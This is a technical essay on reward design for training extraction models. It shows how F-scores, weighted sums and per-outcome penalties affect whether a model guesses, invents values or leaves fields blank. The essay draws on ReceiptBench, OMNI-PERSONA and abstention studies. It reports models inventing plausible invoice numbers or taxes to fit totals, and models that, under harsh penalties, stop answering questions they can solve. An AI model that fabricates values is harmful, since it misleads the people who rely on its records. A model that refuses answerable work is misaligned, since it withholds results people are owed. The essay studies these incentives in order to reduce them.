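In the first layout, each correct null leaves both sets empty and earns full marks for its key, so the result is the same as under the rules of Zhang and colleagues. In the third, a correct null earns nothing, but an invented value still adds an unmatched entry to the output's set and lowers the F1.

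The second layout is the dangerous one because the program ignores top-level keys that are absent from the reference, so B gets a perfect score despite inventing four values. If reference records left out blank fields in this way, training would push a model to fill in every field, even though the reward is nominally an F1 that treats precision and recall equally.

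## Weighted sums and F-scores: when an uncertain field is worth including

If correct nulls earn nothing, Output A has the better precision on the twelve-field invoice and Output B has the better recall. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

$$S = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha) R$$

The precision weight α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.7, A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 and B scores 0.767. With α at 0.3, A scores 0.825 and B scores 0.900. They tie when α is 3/7, or about 0.43.

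The other common choice is the F-beta score, a weighted harmonic mean of the two measures. If C is the number of correct fields, n the number of fields output and G the number of fields with a value in the reference record, then

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,C}{n + \beta^2 G}$$

A beta above 1 favours recall, a beta below 1 favours precision, and F1 treats them equally.

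Van Rijsbergen derived the formula in *Information Retrieval* (1979) from a model of what the user of a search system wants. This user might give up a point of precision for a point of recall once but refuse to do it again, because each further point of recall is worth less than the last. Beta is the ratio of recall to precision at which the user values another point of either equally. With a beta of 2, this happens when recall is twice as high as precision. (The book prints the ratio as precision over recall, but differentiating its formula gives recall over precision.) The formula squares beta, so a beta of 2 gives recall four times the weight of precision.

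A weighted sum has no such diminishing returns. It trades precision for recall at the same rate however lopsided the record is. The difference shows up in a third record, which has one correct field and eleven blanks:

| Reward | Output A | Output B | One correct field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.7 | 0.925 | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.563 |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.900 | 0.388 |
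| F0.5 | 0.938 | 0.714 | 0.417 |
| F1 | 0.857 | 0.800 | 0.222 |
| F2 | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.152 |

At an α of 0.7, the nearly empty record scores almost as well as B, which has all eight correct values and four invented ones. Above about 0.72, the nearly empty record scores better. With an F-score, it beats B only if beta is below about 0.27. A developer who wants a cautious model is safer with F0.5 than with a high α, because a high α comes close to rewarding a model for leaving nearly every field empty.

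Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, give a more formal reason to prefer F-scores. They show that every F-beta score satisfies a set of axioms for ranking classifiers, while the plain average of precision and recall does not. They also show that no single beta balances precision and recall the same way on all data. Suppose a model wrongly fills one in ten of the fields that should be blank. That adds nine false values to at most ten true ones on a form with 90 blank fields out of 100, but only one false value to as many as ninety true ones if 10 fields are blank. With the same beta, the ranking of models will mostly follow precision on the first form and recall on the second.

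### Deriving the inclusion threshold

These scores compare finished records. To see what a reward teaches a model to do when it is unsure, consider one field at a time. Suppose a model has filled n fields and can expect C of them to be correct. It could fill one more, and the value it has in mind has a probability p of being correct. Hold G, the number of values in the reference record, fixed. For F-beta:

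1. Without the extra field, the expected score is (1 + β²)C / (n + β²G).
2. The extra field adds 1 to n whether or not it is right, and adds p to the expected number of correct fields. The expected score becomes (1 + β²)(C + p) / (n + 1 + β²G).
3. The second score is higher than the first when p(n + β²G) > C.
4. Dividing both sides by n + β²G gives the inclusion threshold:

$$p > \frac{C}{n + \beta^2 G} = \frac{F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

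A field is worth including if its chance of being correct exceeds the record's current F-score divided by 1 + β². For F1, the threshold is half the current score.

The same steps for the weighted sum give

$$p > \frac{\alpha P}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n+1}{G}}$$

When the output, including the new field, is as long as the reference record, the denominator is 1 and the threshold is α × P. The threshold is higher for shorter outputs and lower for longer ones.

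Output A has six correct fields and the reference record has eight. The table shows how sure the model must be of a seventh value for adding it to raise the expected reward.

| Reward | Threshold for a seventh field |
|---|---|
| Precision alone | 100% |
| F0.5 | 75% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.7 | 73% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 53% |
| F1 | 43% |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.3 | 33% |
| F2 | 16% |
| Recall alone | 0% |

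If the reward is precision alone, the best record contains only the field the model is surest of, because adding any less certain field lowers the expected average. Rewarding only recall makes every guess with any chance of being right worth including. Similarly, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that rewarding only coverage made free-text answers longer and less precise, and they switched to an F-beta reward.

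The probability p doesn't distinguish a misread value from an invented one, since both lower precision by the same amount compared with a blank. Developers can't use α or beta to penalize an invented due date more heavily than a misread one. They would need a reward that sets a separate score for each outcome.

F-scores also limit how cautious a reward can be. Since F1 can't exceed 1, its threshold can't exceed 50%, and a guess that is more likely right than wrong is always worth making. The maximum threshold is 20% for F2 and 80% for F0.5. If a company wants a model to be at least 90% sure of a bank account number before entering it, beta must be 1/3 or less. At exactly 1/3, the threshold reaches 90% only when the rest of the record is perfect. If the F-score is 0.8, the threshold drops to 72%.

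### Hard documents and long-shot guesses

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove a theorem closely related to the F1 threshold in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate and it labels an item positive whenever the probability is above some threshold, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve. The one-field derivation shows why. If items are added from most to least probable, each one raises F1 as long as its probability is above half the current score. F1 reaches its maximum when no remaining item passes that test.

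The threshold is therefore lower for a worse model or a harder document. At an F1 of 0.3, a guess with a 16% chance of being right is worth including.

Suppose a clean invoice has eight values in its reference record and twelve fields in its schema. The model is 95% sure of seven fields, and its guess for each of the other five has a 20% chance of being right. Filling only the seven gives an expected F1 of 0.89. Adding one of the guesses lowers it to 0.86, so the model should leave the other five blank.

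On a blurred scan, the model is 90% sure of one field, and its guess for each of the other eleven has a 20% chance of being right. Filling only the 90% field gives an expected F1 of 0.20. The guesses are as uncertain as those on the clean invoice, but here each one raises the expected F1, which reaches 0.31 with all twelve fields filled. That record has about three correct values and nine wrong ones. Under F0.5, the model would score best by leaving the other eleven fields blank.

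*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) expresses the same effect as a pair of penalties. Maximizing F-beta is equivalent to minimizing the total penalty when each miss adds 1 + β² − F and each false inclusion adds F, where F is the best achievable score. For F1, if a model can reach 0.9, the penalties are nearly equal, at 1.1 for a miss and 0.9 for a false inclusion. If it can only reach 0.3, they are 1.7 and 0.3, so a miss is penalized almost six times as heavily as a false inclusion. The developer doesn't choose this ratio, and it changes as the model improves. Early in training, when scores are low, F1 may encourage guesses that it later penalizes.

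Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) show in *Optimizing F-Measures* how much the threshold can matter on hard items. They generated 5,000 synthetic test items, each more likely negative than positive, and used the true probabilities to label them. F1 was 21% with a fixed threshold suited to an easier mix of items, and 38% when they chose the labels to maximize expected F1 on these particular items.

Lipton and colleagues found a more absurd case when they assigned biomedical articles subject terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. They set each term's threshold to maximize the average of the terms' F1 scores. The classifier had almost no useful information about some of the rare terms, so their best possible F1 scores were close to zero, and so were their thresholds. "Platypus", with a threshold of about 0.02%, was one of several terms assigned to more than a third of the test articles.

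A reward that averages F1 over parts of a record could have a milder version of this problem, because each part has its own threshold for including an uncertain field. If the model handles one part badly, adding fields that are probably wrong to that part raises the expected reward, even when the rest of the record is excellent.

Such unlikely guesses may be acceptable in a search index. In a payment system, the model should become more cautious as the scan gets worse, but F1 rewards it for becoming less cautious.

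### What the threshold assumes

The derivation assumes that the model's probabilities, p, are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the values to which it assigns a probability of 30% are right. Ye and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by choosing labels with a deliberately wrong estimate of how common positives were. F1 generally fell as the estimate moved away from the truth, and it was more sensitive to the error when positives were rare.

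In reinforcement learning, the model fills a field in some samples and leaves it blank in others, and training favours whichever gets more reward on average. That depends on how often guesses of that kind are right in the training documents. The model doesn't have to state a probability or apply a rule, but it does need some way to tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Otherwise, it will learn to treat both the same way.

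The other assumption is that G is known. In practice, a model that is unsure whether an invoice has a purchase order number is also unsure how many values the reference record contains. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, give an example that translates easily into fields. Imagine two types of form, each with four fields, and a model that can read any value that is there but has to decide in advance which fields to fill:

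- On the first type, exactly one field has a value. It is field 1 half the time, field 2 or field 3 a fifth of the time each, and field 4 a tenth of the time.
- On the second type, half the forms are completely blank. The other half have a value in field 1 and in one other field.

Each field is as likely to have a value on the first type of form as on the second. On the first type, filling only field 1 is best, with an expected F1 of 0.5. On the second, filling field 1 scores 0.33, while leaving everything blank scores 0.5, because a blank output for a blank form counts as perfect. Finding the best record therefore requires knowing which fields tend to have values together, as well as the probability for each field.

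Filling the most likely fields first may not even be right. In another of their examples, the best output includes an item with a 39% chance and leaves out one with a 40% chance. The 40% item appears only alongside at least five others, so getting it right adds little to F1. The 39% item always appears alone, so getting it right gives a perfect score.

These examples are deliberately extreme. Waegeman and colleagues also compared an exact method, which allows for such dependence, with simpler ones on real datasets, and found no clear winner. The threshold is probably a good guide for long records, where one uncertain field hardly changes G. It is less reliable for short records and for documents that may have nothing to extract. Lipton and colleagues proved their theorem for a single F1 over a large pool of items, whereas a GRPO reward scores each record separately. Puthiya Parambath and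 colleagues note that their result doesn't cover an F-score computed for each example and then averaged.

### Favouring recall without rewarding everything

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) chose a beta of 2 in *LongRLVR*. Their task is similar in structure to document extraction. The model receives a long text divided into numbered chunks, lists the chunks it needs to answer a question, and then answers the question. Part of the reward is the F2 score of the list. They point out that recall alone would teach the model to select every chunk.

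Under F2, a chunk is worth listing if its chance of being relevant exceeds a fifth of the current score, so the threshold is never above 20%. This low threshold suits the task, because one missing chunk can make a question unanswerable, while an extra one is only a distraction. When Chen and colleagues varied beta, a value of 2 gave the best results on LongBench v2, a test of long-document question answering. They report that a lower beta made the model too conservative to find all the evidence and a higher one brought in too much irrelevant text.

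*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) uses GRPO to train models to extract traces of an attack, such as web addresses and file names, from malicious scripts. The reward has separate terms for precision and recall. To stop a model from listing everything it sees, the reward divides recall by 1 + 0.65E, where E is the number of false entries. If a model has four correct entries and no false ones, adding a fifth raises the expected recall term only if that entry has more than about a 61% chance of being right (leaving aside the separate treatment of each type of trace). With ordinary recall, any chance above zero would be enough.

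### ChestPheNoT

*ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the plain average of precision and recall to train small models that turn chest X-ray reports into JSON. The JSON should list only the findings that the report mentions, out of 13 possible ones such as lung opacity. Each entry gives the finding's name, its status (present, absent or uncertain) and a supporting quotation.

The reward ignores the quotations, apart from requiring that each entry has one, and compares pairs of finding and status. Its main term is

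$$\text{Match} = \frac{P + R}{2}$$

where P and R are the precision and recall of those pairs. Match is 1 if the output and the reference record are both empty and 0 if only one is. The full reward is 0.7 × Match, plus 0.15 if the output follows the required format. Suppose the reference has four pairs and the model outputs three, two of them correct. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.5, Match is 0.58, and the reward is 0.56.

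As an exception, the reward is 0, without the 0.15 for format, if the reference contains findings and the output has none. Otherwise a model could collect the format credit on every report by returning an empty list. As a side effect, when the model can tell that a report has findings, even a hopeless guess earns more than an empty list, because a well-formed list in which every finding is wrong still gets 0.15. When the reference is empty, however, an invented finding reduces the reward from 0.85 to 0.15.

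Yu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The reference records for training came from CheXbert, an existing labelling program, but people labelled the test reports. The table shows F1 for findings marked as present, before and after GRPO:

| Model size | Same source as training | Same source, other labelling scheme | Another institution |
|---|---|---|---|
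| 0.5 billion | 83.0 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 79.9 | 75.2 → 78.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 83.7 → 84.0 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 79.6 → 81.1 |
| 3 billion | 84.2 → 84.2 | 79.8 → 81.3 | 82.3 → 84.6 |

GRPO made almost no difference on reports like those in training, but it helped by 1.5 to 2.9 points on reports from another institution. For the largest model, only the 1.5-point gain under the other labelling scheme was statistically significant. Each figure comes from a single training run. Yu and colleagues describe GRPO as an optional refinement.

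Since these are F1 scores, they don't show whether GRPO reduced invented findings or missed ones. The test procedure would also hide some of the change. For each report the models write five lists, and a finding goes into the final record only if at least three of the lists include it. A guess that appears in 30% of a model's lists would therefore enter the record only about 16% of the time. So GRPO could have made the models guess noticeably more or less often with little effect on the final scores.

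## Separate prices for filled and blank fields

A developer who wants to penalize invented and misread values differently can set a reward for each outcome instead of computing precision and recall. Wang and colleagues did this for ReceiptBench, their dataset of receipts and tickets. Their method, Metric-Aware GRPO, compares each of the 19 fields with the reference record and assigns one of four rewards:

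| Reference record | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Value | Similarity of the two, from 0 to 1 |
| Value | Blank | 0 |
| Blank | Blank | 0.3 |
| Blank | Value | −0.5 |

The record's reward is the average over the 19 fields. The program measures similarity differently depending on the field. It requires an exact match for a tax number, uses a small language model to check whether two seller names mean the same thing, and pairs up line items with the Hungarian algorithm.

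On the twelve-field invoice, Output A (six correct values, two omissions, four correct blanks) and Output B (eight correct values, four invented ones) get

$$A = \frac{6 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 + 4 \times 0.3}{12} = 0.60 \qquad B = \frac{8 \times 1 - 4 \times 0.5}{12} = 0.50$$

A record with one correct field and eleven blanks gets 0.18, and an empty record gets 0.10. So this reward scores the cautious record higher than the one with invented values, and the empty record is far from scoring best.

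### When filling a field pays

Suppose the model can't tell whether an invoice has a purchase order number. Let q be the probability that it has one, and s the similarity score the model can expect if it does.

1. Filling the field earns q × s − 0.5 × (1 − q) on average.
2. Leaving it blank earns 0.3 × (1 − q).
3. Filling therefore pays more when q × s > 0.8 × (1 − q), which is the same as

$$q > \frac{0.8}{0.8 + s}$$

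For a model that reads every value perfectly, the expected similarity s is 1 and the threshold is 44%. The threshold rises to 62% when s is 0.5 and to 76% when s is 0.25. Unlike the F-score thresholds, these don't depend on the rest of the record. A blurred scan lowers s and so raises the threshold, whereas under F1 it lowers the threshold.

The 0.8 is the difference between the rewards for a correct blank (0.3) and an invented value (−0.5). Only this difference affects the decision, and the same is true of training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average, so rewards of 0.8 and 0 would train the model in the same way. Comparing each error with the correct response is therefore more informative than looking at its reward alone. An invented field loses 0.8, an omitted field loses 1, and a misread field loses up to 1. Despite the negative number in the table, this reward treats an invented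 field as slightly less serious than an omitted one.

Plain accuracy would set a slightly stricter threshold. Under the scoring rules of Zhang and colleagues, every error in a single-value field lowers the score by 1, so a perfect reader would need q above 50%, rather than 44%, before filling a field.

### Misread values

The reward encourages guessing when a document clearly has a value but the model can't read it. If an invoice has a smudged tax number and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, writing the guess earns 0.05 on average. Leaving the field blank earns 0, the same as a misread value. When the guess is wrong, the accounts department gets a plausible but false tax number, which is no easier to catch than one the model invented for an invoice that had none.

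*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper concludes that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimize models for such tests. This argument is based on incentives rather than a training experiment, but it applies directly to the tax number.

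Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering pays when

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives for the common scheme of +1, 0 and −1. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 (the paper by Kalai and colleagues prints 2), and 90% needs 9.

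Adding a penalty for misread values to the ReceiptBench table would close the gap. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong tax number, the model should leave the smudged number blank unless it is more than 50% sure. The reward in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* for extracting traces of attacks from malicious scripts penalizes both kinds of false entry. Its precision term is negative, as low as −0.45, when every entry in an output is false. The penalty is larger if the script contained no traces than if the model missed real ones.

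### Setting prices from real costs

With separate prices, a developer can base each penalty on the loss that the error causes. Let H be the loss from an invented value, W the loss from a misread one and O the loss from an omission. Let q be the chance that the source contains a value for the field, and a the chance that the model reads the value correctly when there is one. The expected loss from leaving the field blank is q × O, and the expected loss from filling it is q × (1 − a) × W + (1 − q) × H. The model should fill the field when the second is lower than the first, and the reward will favor that choice if each error's penalty is proportional to its loss.

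The costs can differ by field. Suppose a clerk looks up every blank on an invoice, which costs €2 whether or not there turns out to be a value. A wrong entry costs E euros, whether the model misread it or invented it. Filling then pays when the chance of being right exceeds 1 − 2/E. With some made-up but plausible costs:

| Field | Cost of a wrong value | Fill if at least this sure | Penalty, if a correct value earns 1 and a blank 0 |
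|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | €2,000 | 99.9% | 999 |
| Due date | €20 | 90% | 9 |
| Purchase order number | €8 | 75% | 3 |
| Delivery date | €3 | 33% | 0.5 |

No single beta or precision weight could produce all four thresholds in the same record.

Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection is serious for a general chatbot or a public benchmark, but much weaker for a company that trains a model on one schema and knows where each field is used. Rough estimates are good enough for most fields. If a wrong due date costs €10 instead of €20, the threshold only drops from 90% to 80%.

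The right penalties for invented and missing fields also depend on what the data is for. *ARETE* (2025), which describes software that extracts species locations from scientific texts, calls false locations the most damaging error for conservation, because underestimating a species' extinction risk is harder to recover from than overprotecting it.

The penalties differ so much that if the reward averages the fields on the scale in the last column, one wrong bank account number outweighs every other field on the invoice. The developer could divide that field's rewards by 999, which would reduce its penalty to 1 without changing the threshold. But a correct account number would then earn only 0.001 more than a blank, so the model would have almost no incentive to learn to read one.

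### Why high prices can empty the record

Wang and colleagues kept the reward for a correct blank at 0.3 because they feared that a higher one would teach the model to leave everything blank. The threshold formula supports the concern. If a correct blank earned 1 and an invented value still got −0.5, the thresholds would rise from 44%, 62% and 76% to 60%, 75% and 86%. A model that reads well would still fill most fields, but one that reads badly might fill only a few.

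A reward can also give credit for empty answers by accident. The developers of OCRia-1, a model that converts document images into text, test every term of their reward on constructed answers before training. According to the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), terms with nothing to compare originally returned a fixed middle score, which gave an empty answer a quarter of the summed score. Those terms must now return 0. Developers of extraction rewards could easily run the same check by scoring an empty record and a fully invented one for a range of documents.

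Training doesn't always teach a model to follow the thresholds. The evidence comes from question answering and logic puzzles, where "I don't know" is equivalent to leaving a field blank. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports on models trained on puzzles about who is lying, with penalties for wrong answers from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model almost always answered and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of responses were wrong, and the models declined 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything, even though any answer above 95% confidence should still have been worth giving. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this had fallen back to 10% by step 300.

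A small change in the reward for abstaining can also change a model's behavior abruptly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the reward for "I don't know" from −1 to 0, while correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1. At −1, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, a model should decline only if it is less than 5% sure, yet the share of questions answered dropped sharply. Raising the reward further, even to 0, made little difference. So a developer who computes a threshold of 75% for purchase order numbers shouldn't expect training to match it exactly.

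Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. The decisions to answer different questions partly depend on the same parameters, so learning to decline one question makes the model more likely to decline others. If answering everything loses points on average, the model begins by answering less across the board, including where it is usually right. With few answers left to reward, it has little chance to learn which ones were worth giving. The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because its pull on the decision to answer weakens at the same rate. In their experiments, within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could demonstrably still solve. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar end point for rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every response in a GRPO group declines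 to answer, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

The same model also fills the other fields in a record, so harsh penalties on the bank account number could plausibly make it leave those blank too. One way to reduce this risk is to start with lenient penalties. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this approach on a logic task. The model could collect a sure reward by giving a false verdict, or try for a larger one by giving the true verdict with a justification that a program then checked. When the larger reward was slightly too small from the start, the share of true verdicts fell to between 4 and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 steps. When the researchers trained the model with generous rewards first and then cut them to the same level, the share stayed at 67% or above in all three runs. By then the model had become better at justifying its verdicts,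 so trying for the larger reward still earned more on average than taking the sure one. A developer could raise the penalties on an extraction model once it reads documents well, although no one appears to have tested this.

Che and colleagues prefer to remove the choice from training altogether. The model always gives an answer along with its confidence c, and part of the reward is

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

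where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected value is highest when c equals the true chance of being right, so the model has no reason to overstate or understate it. Software then discards answers below a chosen threshold. In their tests this raised the number of questions answered, the accuracy and the calibration together. For invoices, this would let a company set a different threshold for every field and change it later without retraining. It would still need a great many test invoices to find out whether a stated 99.9% is really 99.9%.

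### What ReceiptBench found

Wang and colleagues trained on about 8,700 images and tested on 2,000. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the overall F1 from 0.655 to 0.774. GRPO with the four reward values then raised it to 0.795. Without any training on the dataset, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.737 and GPT-5 scored 0.708.

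The paper gives precision and F1 but not recall. Recall can be worked out from them as

$$R = \frac{P F_1}{2P - F_1}$$

The last column of the table is calculated this way and doesn't come from the paper. It is approximate where the published scores are averages over several fields. Each cell compares the model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after GRPO.

| Fields and model | Precision | F1 | Calculated recall |
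|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, 8B | 0.832 → 0.879 | 0.774 → 0.795 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| All fields, 4B | 0.813 → 0.869 | 0.772 → 0.779 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
| Line items, 8B | 0.735 → 0.766 | 0.646 → 0.637 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Line items, 4B | 0.676 → 0.748 | 0.648 → 0.622 | 0.62 → 0.53 |

Overall, the 8B model became more precise with no apparent loss of recall, while the 4B model lost some recall. The losses seem confined to line items. For the other three groups of fields in the benchmark (text copied from the image, normalized dates and amounts, and inferred details such as the currency), the same calculation gives slightly higher recall after GRPO for both models.

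The penalty for an invented field can't directly explain the losses on line items, because the −0.5 applies only if the whole list should be blank. A list that should contain items gets only a similarity score. The losses could come from how that score treats extra and missing items. They could also occur because the list counts as one field out of 19 however long it is, so leaving out a single item lowers the reward very little.

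False positives fell in all six fields the paper gives counts for with the 8B model. They fell from 410 to 128 for the normalized invoice date, from 398 to 142 for the invoice number, from 147 to 116 for the seller's address, and from 2,079 to 1,664 for line items. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that GRPO suppressed hallucinations. That is probably right for a field like the invoice number, which many receipts don't have. But misread values normally count as false positives too, so some of the drop may reflect more accurate reading.

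They also sorted the trained 4B model's errors by type and compared them with Gemini-3-Pro's. The 4B model made 248 hallucination errors and Gemini made 516. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini often made up a plausible one instead of leaving the field empty. It also named specific cities on weak evidence, such as London because of a pound sign, and sometimes changed the price of a line item or added a tax that wasn't there so that the items matched the total. The 4B model's most common error was a missing value. It made 849 of these, more than three times its number of hallucinations, even though its training reward penalized omissions slightly more than inventions.

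This comparison is weak evidence about the reward itself, because the 4B model was trained on thousands of examples of when this dataset leaves a field blank, while Gemini was given one example in its prompt. Gemini may have filled in some fields that should have been blank because that one example didn't show enough of the annotators' conventions.

The method failed on the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, whose F1 fell from 0.650 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.447 after GRPO. The reward rose at first, then dropped sharply around steps 220 to 230 while the model moved rapidly away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity for the task, but the 2B model also comes from a different family than the other two, and one failed run isn't enough to tell whether size or family was the cause. They publish precision only for the larger models, so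 it is also unclear whether the 2B model began leaving fields blank or filling them with nonsense.

GRPO with this reward made the 4B and 8B models more precise, but every run used the same four reward values, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the −0.5 or the 0.3. A run with plain field accuracy as the reward would have been a useful comparison, since in theory that reward discourages invented values slightly more.

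### Varying the prices in Omni-Persona

*OMNI-PERSONA* (Lee et al., 2026) varied the prices on a different task. The model receives profiles of four people, each with a photograph, a voice recording and a short text. It must then answer a question about one person, whom it has to identify from a picture, a voice or a description. In 359 of the 750 test questions, that person isn't in any of the profiles and the model should decline to answer. These questions are like fields for which the document gives no value.

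They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with three sets of prices and kept everything else the same. A correct answer always earned 1.

| | Correct refusal | Unneeded refusal | Answer about an absent person | Correct when present (%) | Declined when absent (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 34.0 | 39.6 | 36.7 |
| Symmetric | +1 | −1 | −1 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
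| Abstention-softened | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 39.1 | 8.4 | 24.4 |
| Error-softened | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

All three versions made the model answer more often, including when it should have declined. None matched the overall accuracy of the untrained model. Oh and colleagues conclude that asymmetric rewards alone don't resolve the trade-off. They also conclude that it matters how the softening is distributed, since the error-softened version did much better than the abstention-softened one.

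The second conclusion is doubtful, because the two softened versions create the same incentives. When the person is present, both give 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for declining. When the person is absent, both give 1.5 more for declining than for answering. The training method was a close relative of GRPO that also compares each output with the average of its group, so adding 0.5 to both outcomes when the person is absent should have no effect.

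The ablation doesn't list a penalty for wrong answers about people who are present, so these could be an exception. But if they carried the same penalty as answers about absent people, the abstention-softened version should have produced more refusals, and it produced fewer. The difference between 8.4% and 26.7% is more likely to come from chance variation between runs or from a training detail that the ablation leaves out.

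Changing the mix of training questions had a clearer effect. When trained without any questions about absent people, the model answered correctly 43.0% of the time when the person was present, but declined only 0.6% of the time when the person was absent. With nearly equal numbers of questions about present and absent people, the figures were 24.3% and 63.0%. A ratio of 1 present to 0.6 absent brought correct answers back to roughly the untrained level, while the model still declined a substantial share of the unanswerable questions.

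The same should hold for extraction. A penalty for inventing a purchase order number applies only to training invoices that lack one. If nearly all training invoices have one, the model will rarely incur the penalty, however large it is.

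## Checking values against the document as well as the reference record

The ReceiptBench reward gives −0.5 whenever the model fills a field that the reference record leaves blank. That makes sense if the receipt has no tax number, for example, but the annotator may have missed one in small print at the bottom. A model that finds the number then gets −0.5, whereas leaving the field blank would have earned 0.3. Any reward that compares the output only with a reference record can punish a correct value in this way.

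### Two kinds of precision

The word "precision" covers two different tests. Reference-based precision is the share of a model's filled fields that match the reference record. Source-based precision is the share that the document supports, whatever the reference record contains. They can disagree about a field in either direction:

| Field in the output | Matches the reference record? | Document supports it? |
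|---|---|---|
| Total, which the annotator copied from the invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Tax number in small print, which the annotator overlooked | No | Yes |
| Bank reference, which the annotator took from the accounting system | Yes | No |
| Purchase order number, which the model invented | No | No |

Training against a record that lacks the overlooked tax number teaches a model to leave out fields it has read correctly. The bank reference causes a different problem because the invoice doesn't show it, so a model can match it only by guessing or by remembering other invoices from the same supplier. A reference-based reward encourages this and counts a correct blank as an omission.

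*Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of extraction from farming research, defines hallucination using only the reference record. A value is a hallucination if the model filled a field that is empty in that record. This definition counts the tax number as a hallucination but not the bank reference.

### Incomplete reference records

Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in research forms from German medical notes on prostate cancer patients. One field was the date of a baseline assessment of how well the patient was functioning. In 24 cases, the model gave a value where the reference was blank. The researchers rechecked the notes and found the assessment in 23 of these cases. Of those 23, the model had the right date in 14 and a wrong date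 in 8, and in the remaining case it had apparently written the placeholder for "unknown". Reference-based scoring would have counted all 24 values as hallucinated, including the 14 correct dates.

Gaps can be even larger when annotators have to list everything of a certain kind. *Revisiting DocRED* (2022) re-annotated a dataset of relations between people, places and other entities, adding almost twice as many relations as the original contained. Some may still be missing, according to the paper. A complete and correct list would have had a precision of only about 35% when scored against the original labels.

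Annotators also disagree about what belongs in the reference. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) scored the legal issues that a model extracted from 50 court judgments. For the same model output, recall was 75.5% when the reference included every issue that either annotator had found, and 84.1% when it included only those that both had found.

When the reference record omits values that appear in the document, the reward can train a model to omit them too. Suppose annotators record the delivery date on only 40% of the invoices that show one. A model that always reads the date correctly will match the reference on only 40% of those invoices. If the rest of the record is nearly perfect, including a field raises expected F1 only when its chance of matching is above about 50%, so the model scores best by leaving every delivery date blank. If precision is checked against the document instead, a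 correct date never lowers the score, and it raises recall whenever the annotator recorded it. But if annotators never record a field, the model still has almost no incentive to find it, because recall is measured against the reference.

Developers can also correct the reference before training. When Oami and colleagues noticed mistakes in the human extraction, they rechecked the original publications and updated their reference. Cases where the model and the annotators disagree are a good place to look for errors. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, a study that scored patients' other illnesses, found that the model was right in about a third of the records where it differed from the human consensus. Having two people extract the data reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, according to a review cited in *Core open science practices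 in major medical journals*. In that review, a single reviewer's error rate was typically between 15% and more than 40%.

### References that contain more than the document

The bank reference has real counterparts too. Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues (2026), in *From archive to resource*, extracted details of animal studies from old company reports. When a report lacked a value, curators at Bayer sometimes filled it in from study directors' records or laboratory systems. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees only the report can't match those values. They didn't train the model, so the mismatch only lowers its measured score, but in a training reward it would encourage guessing.

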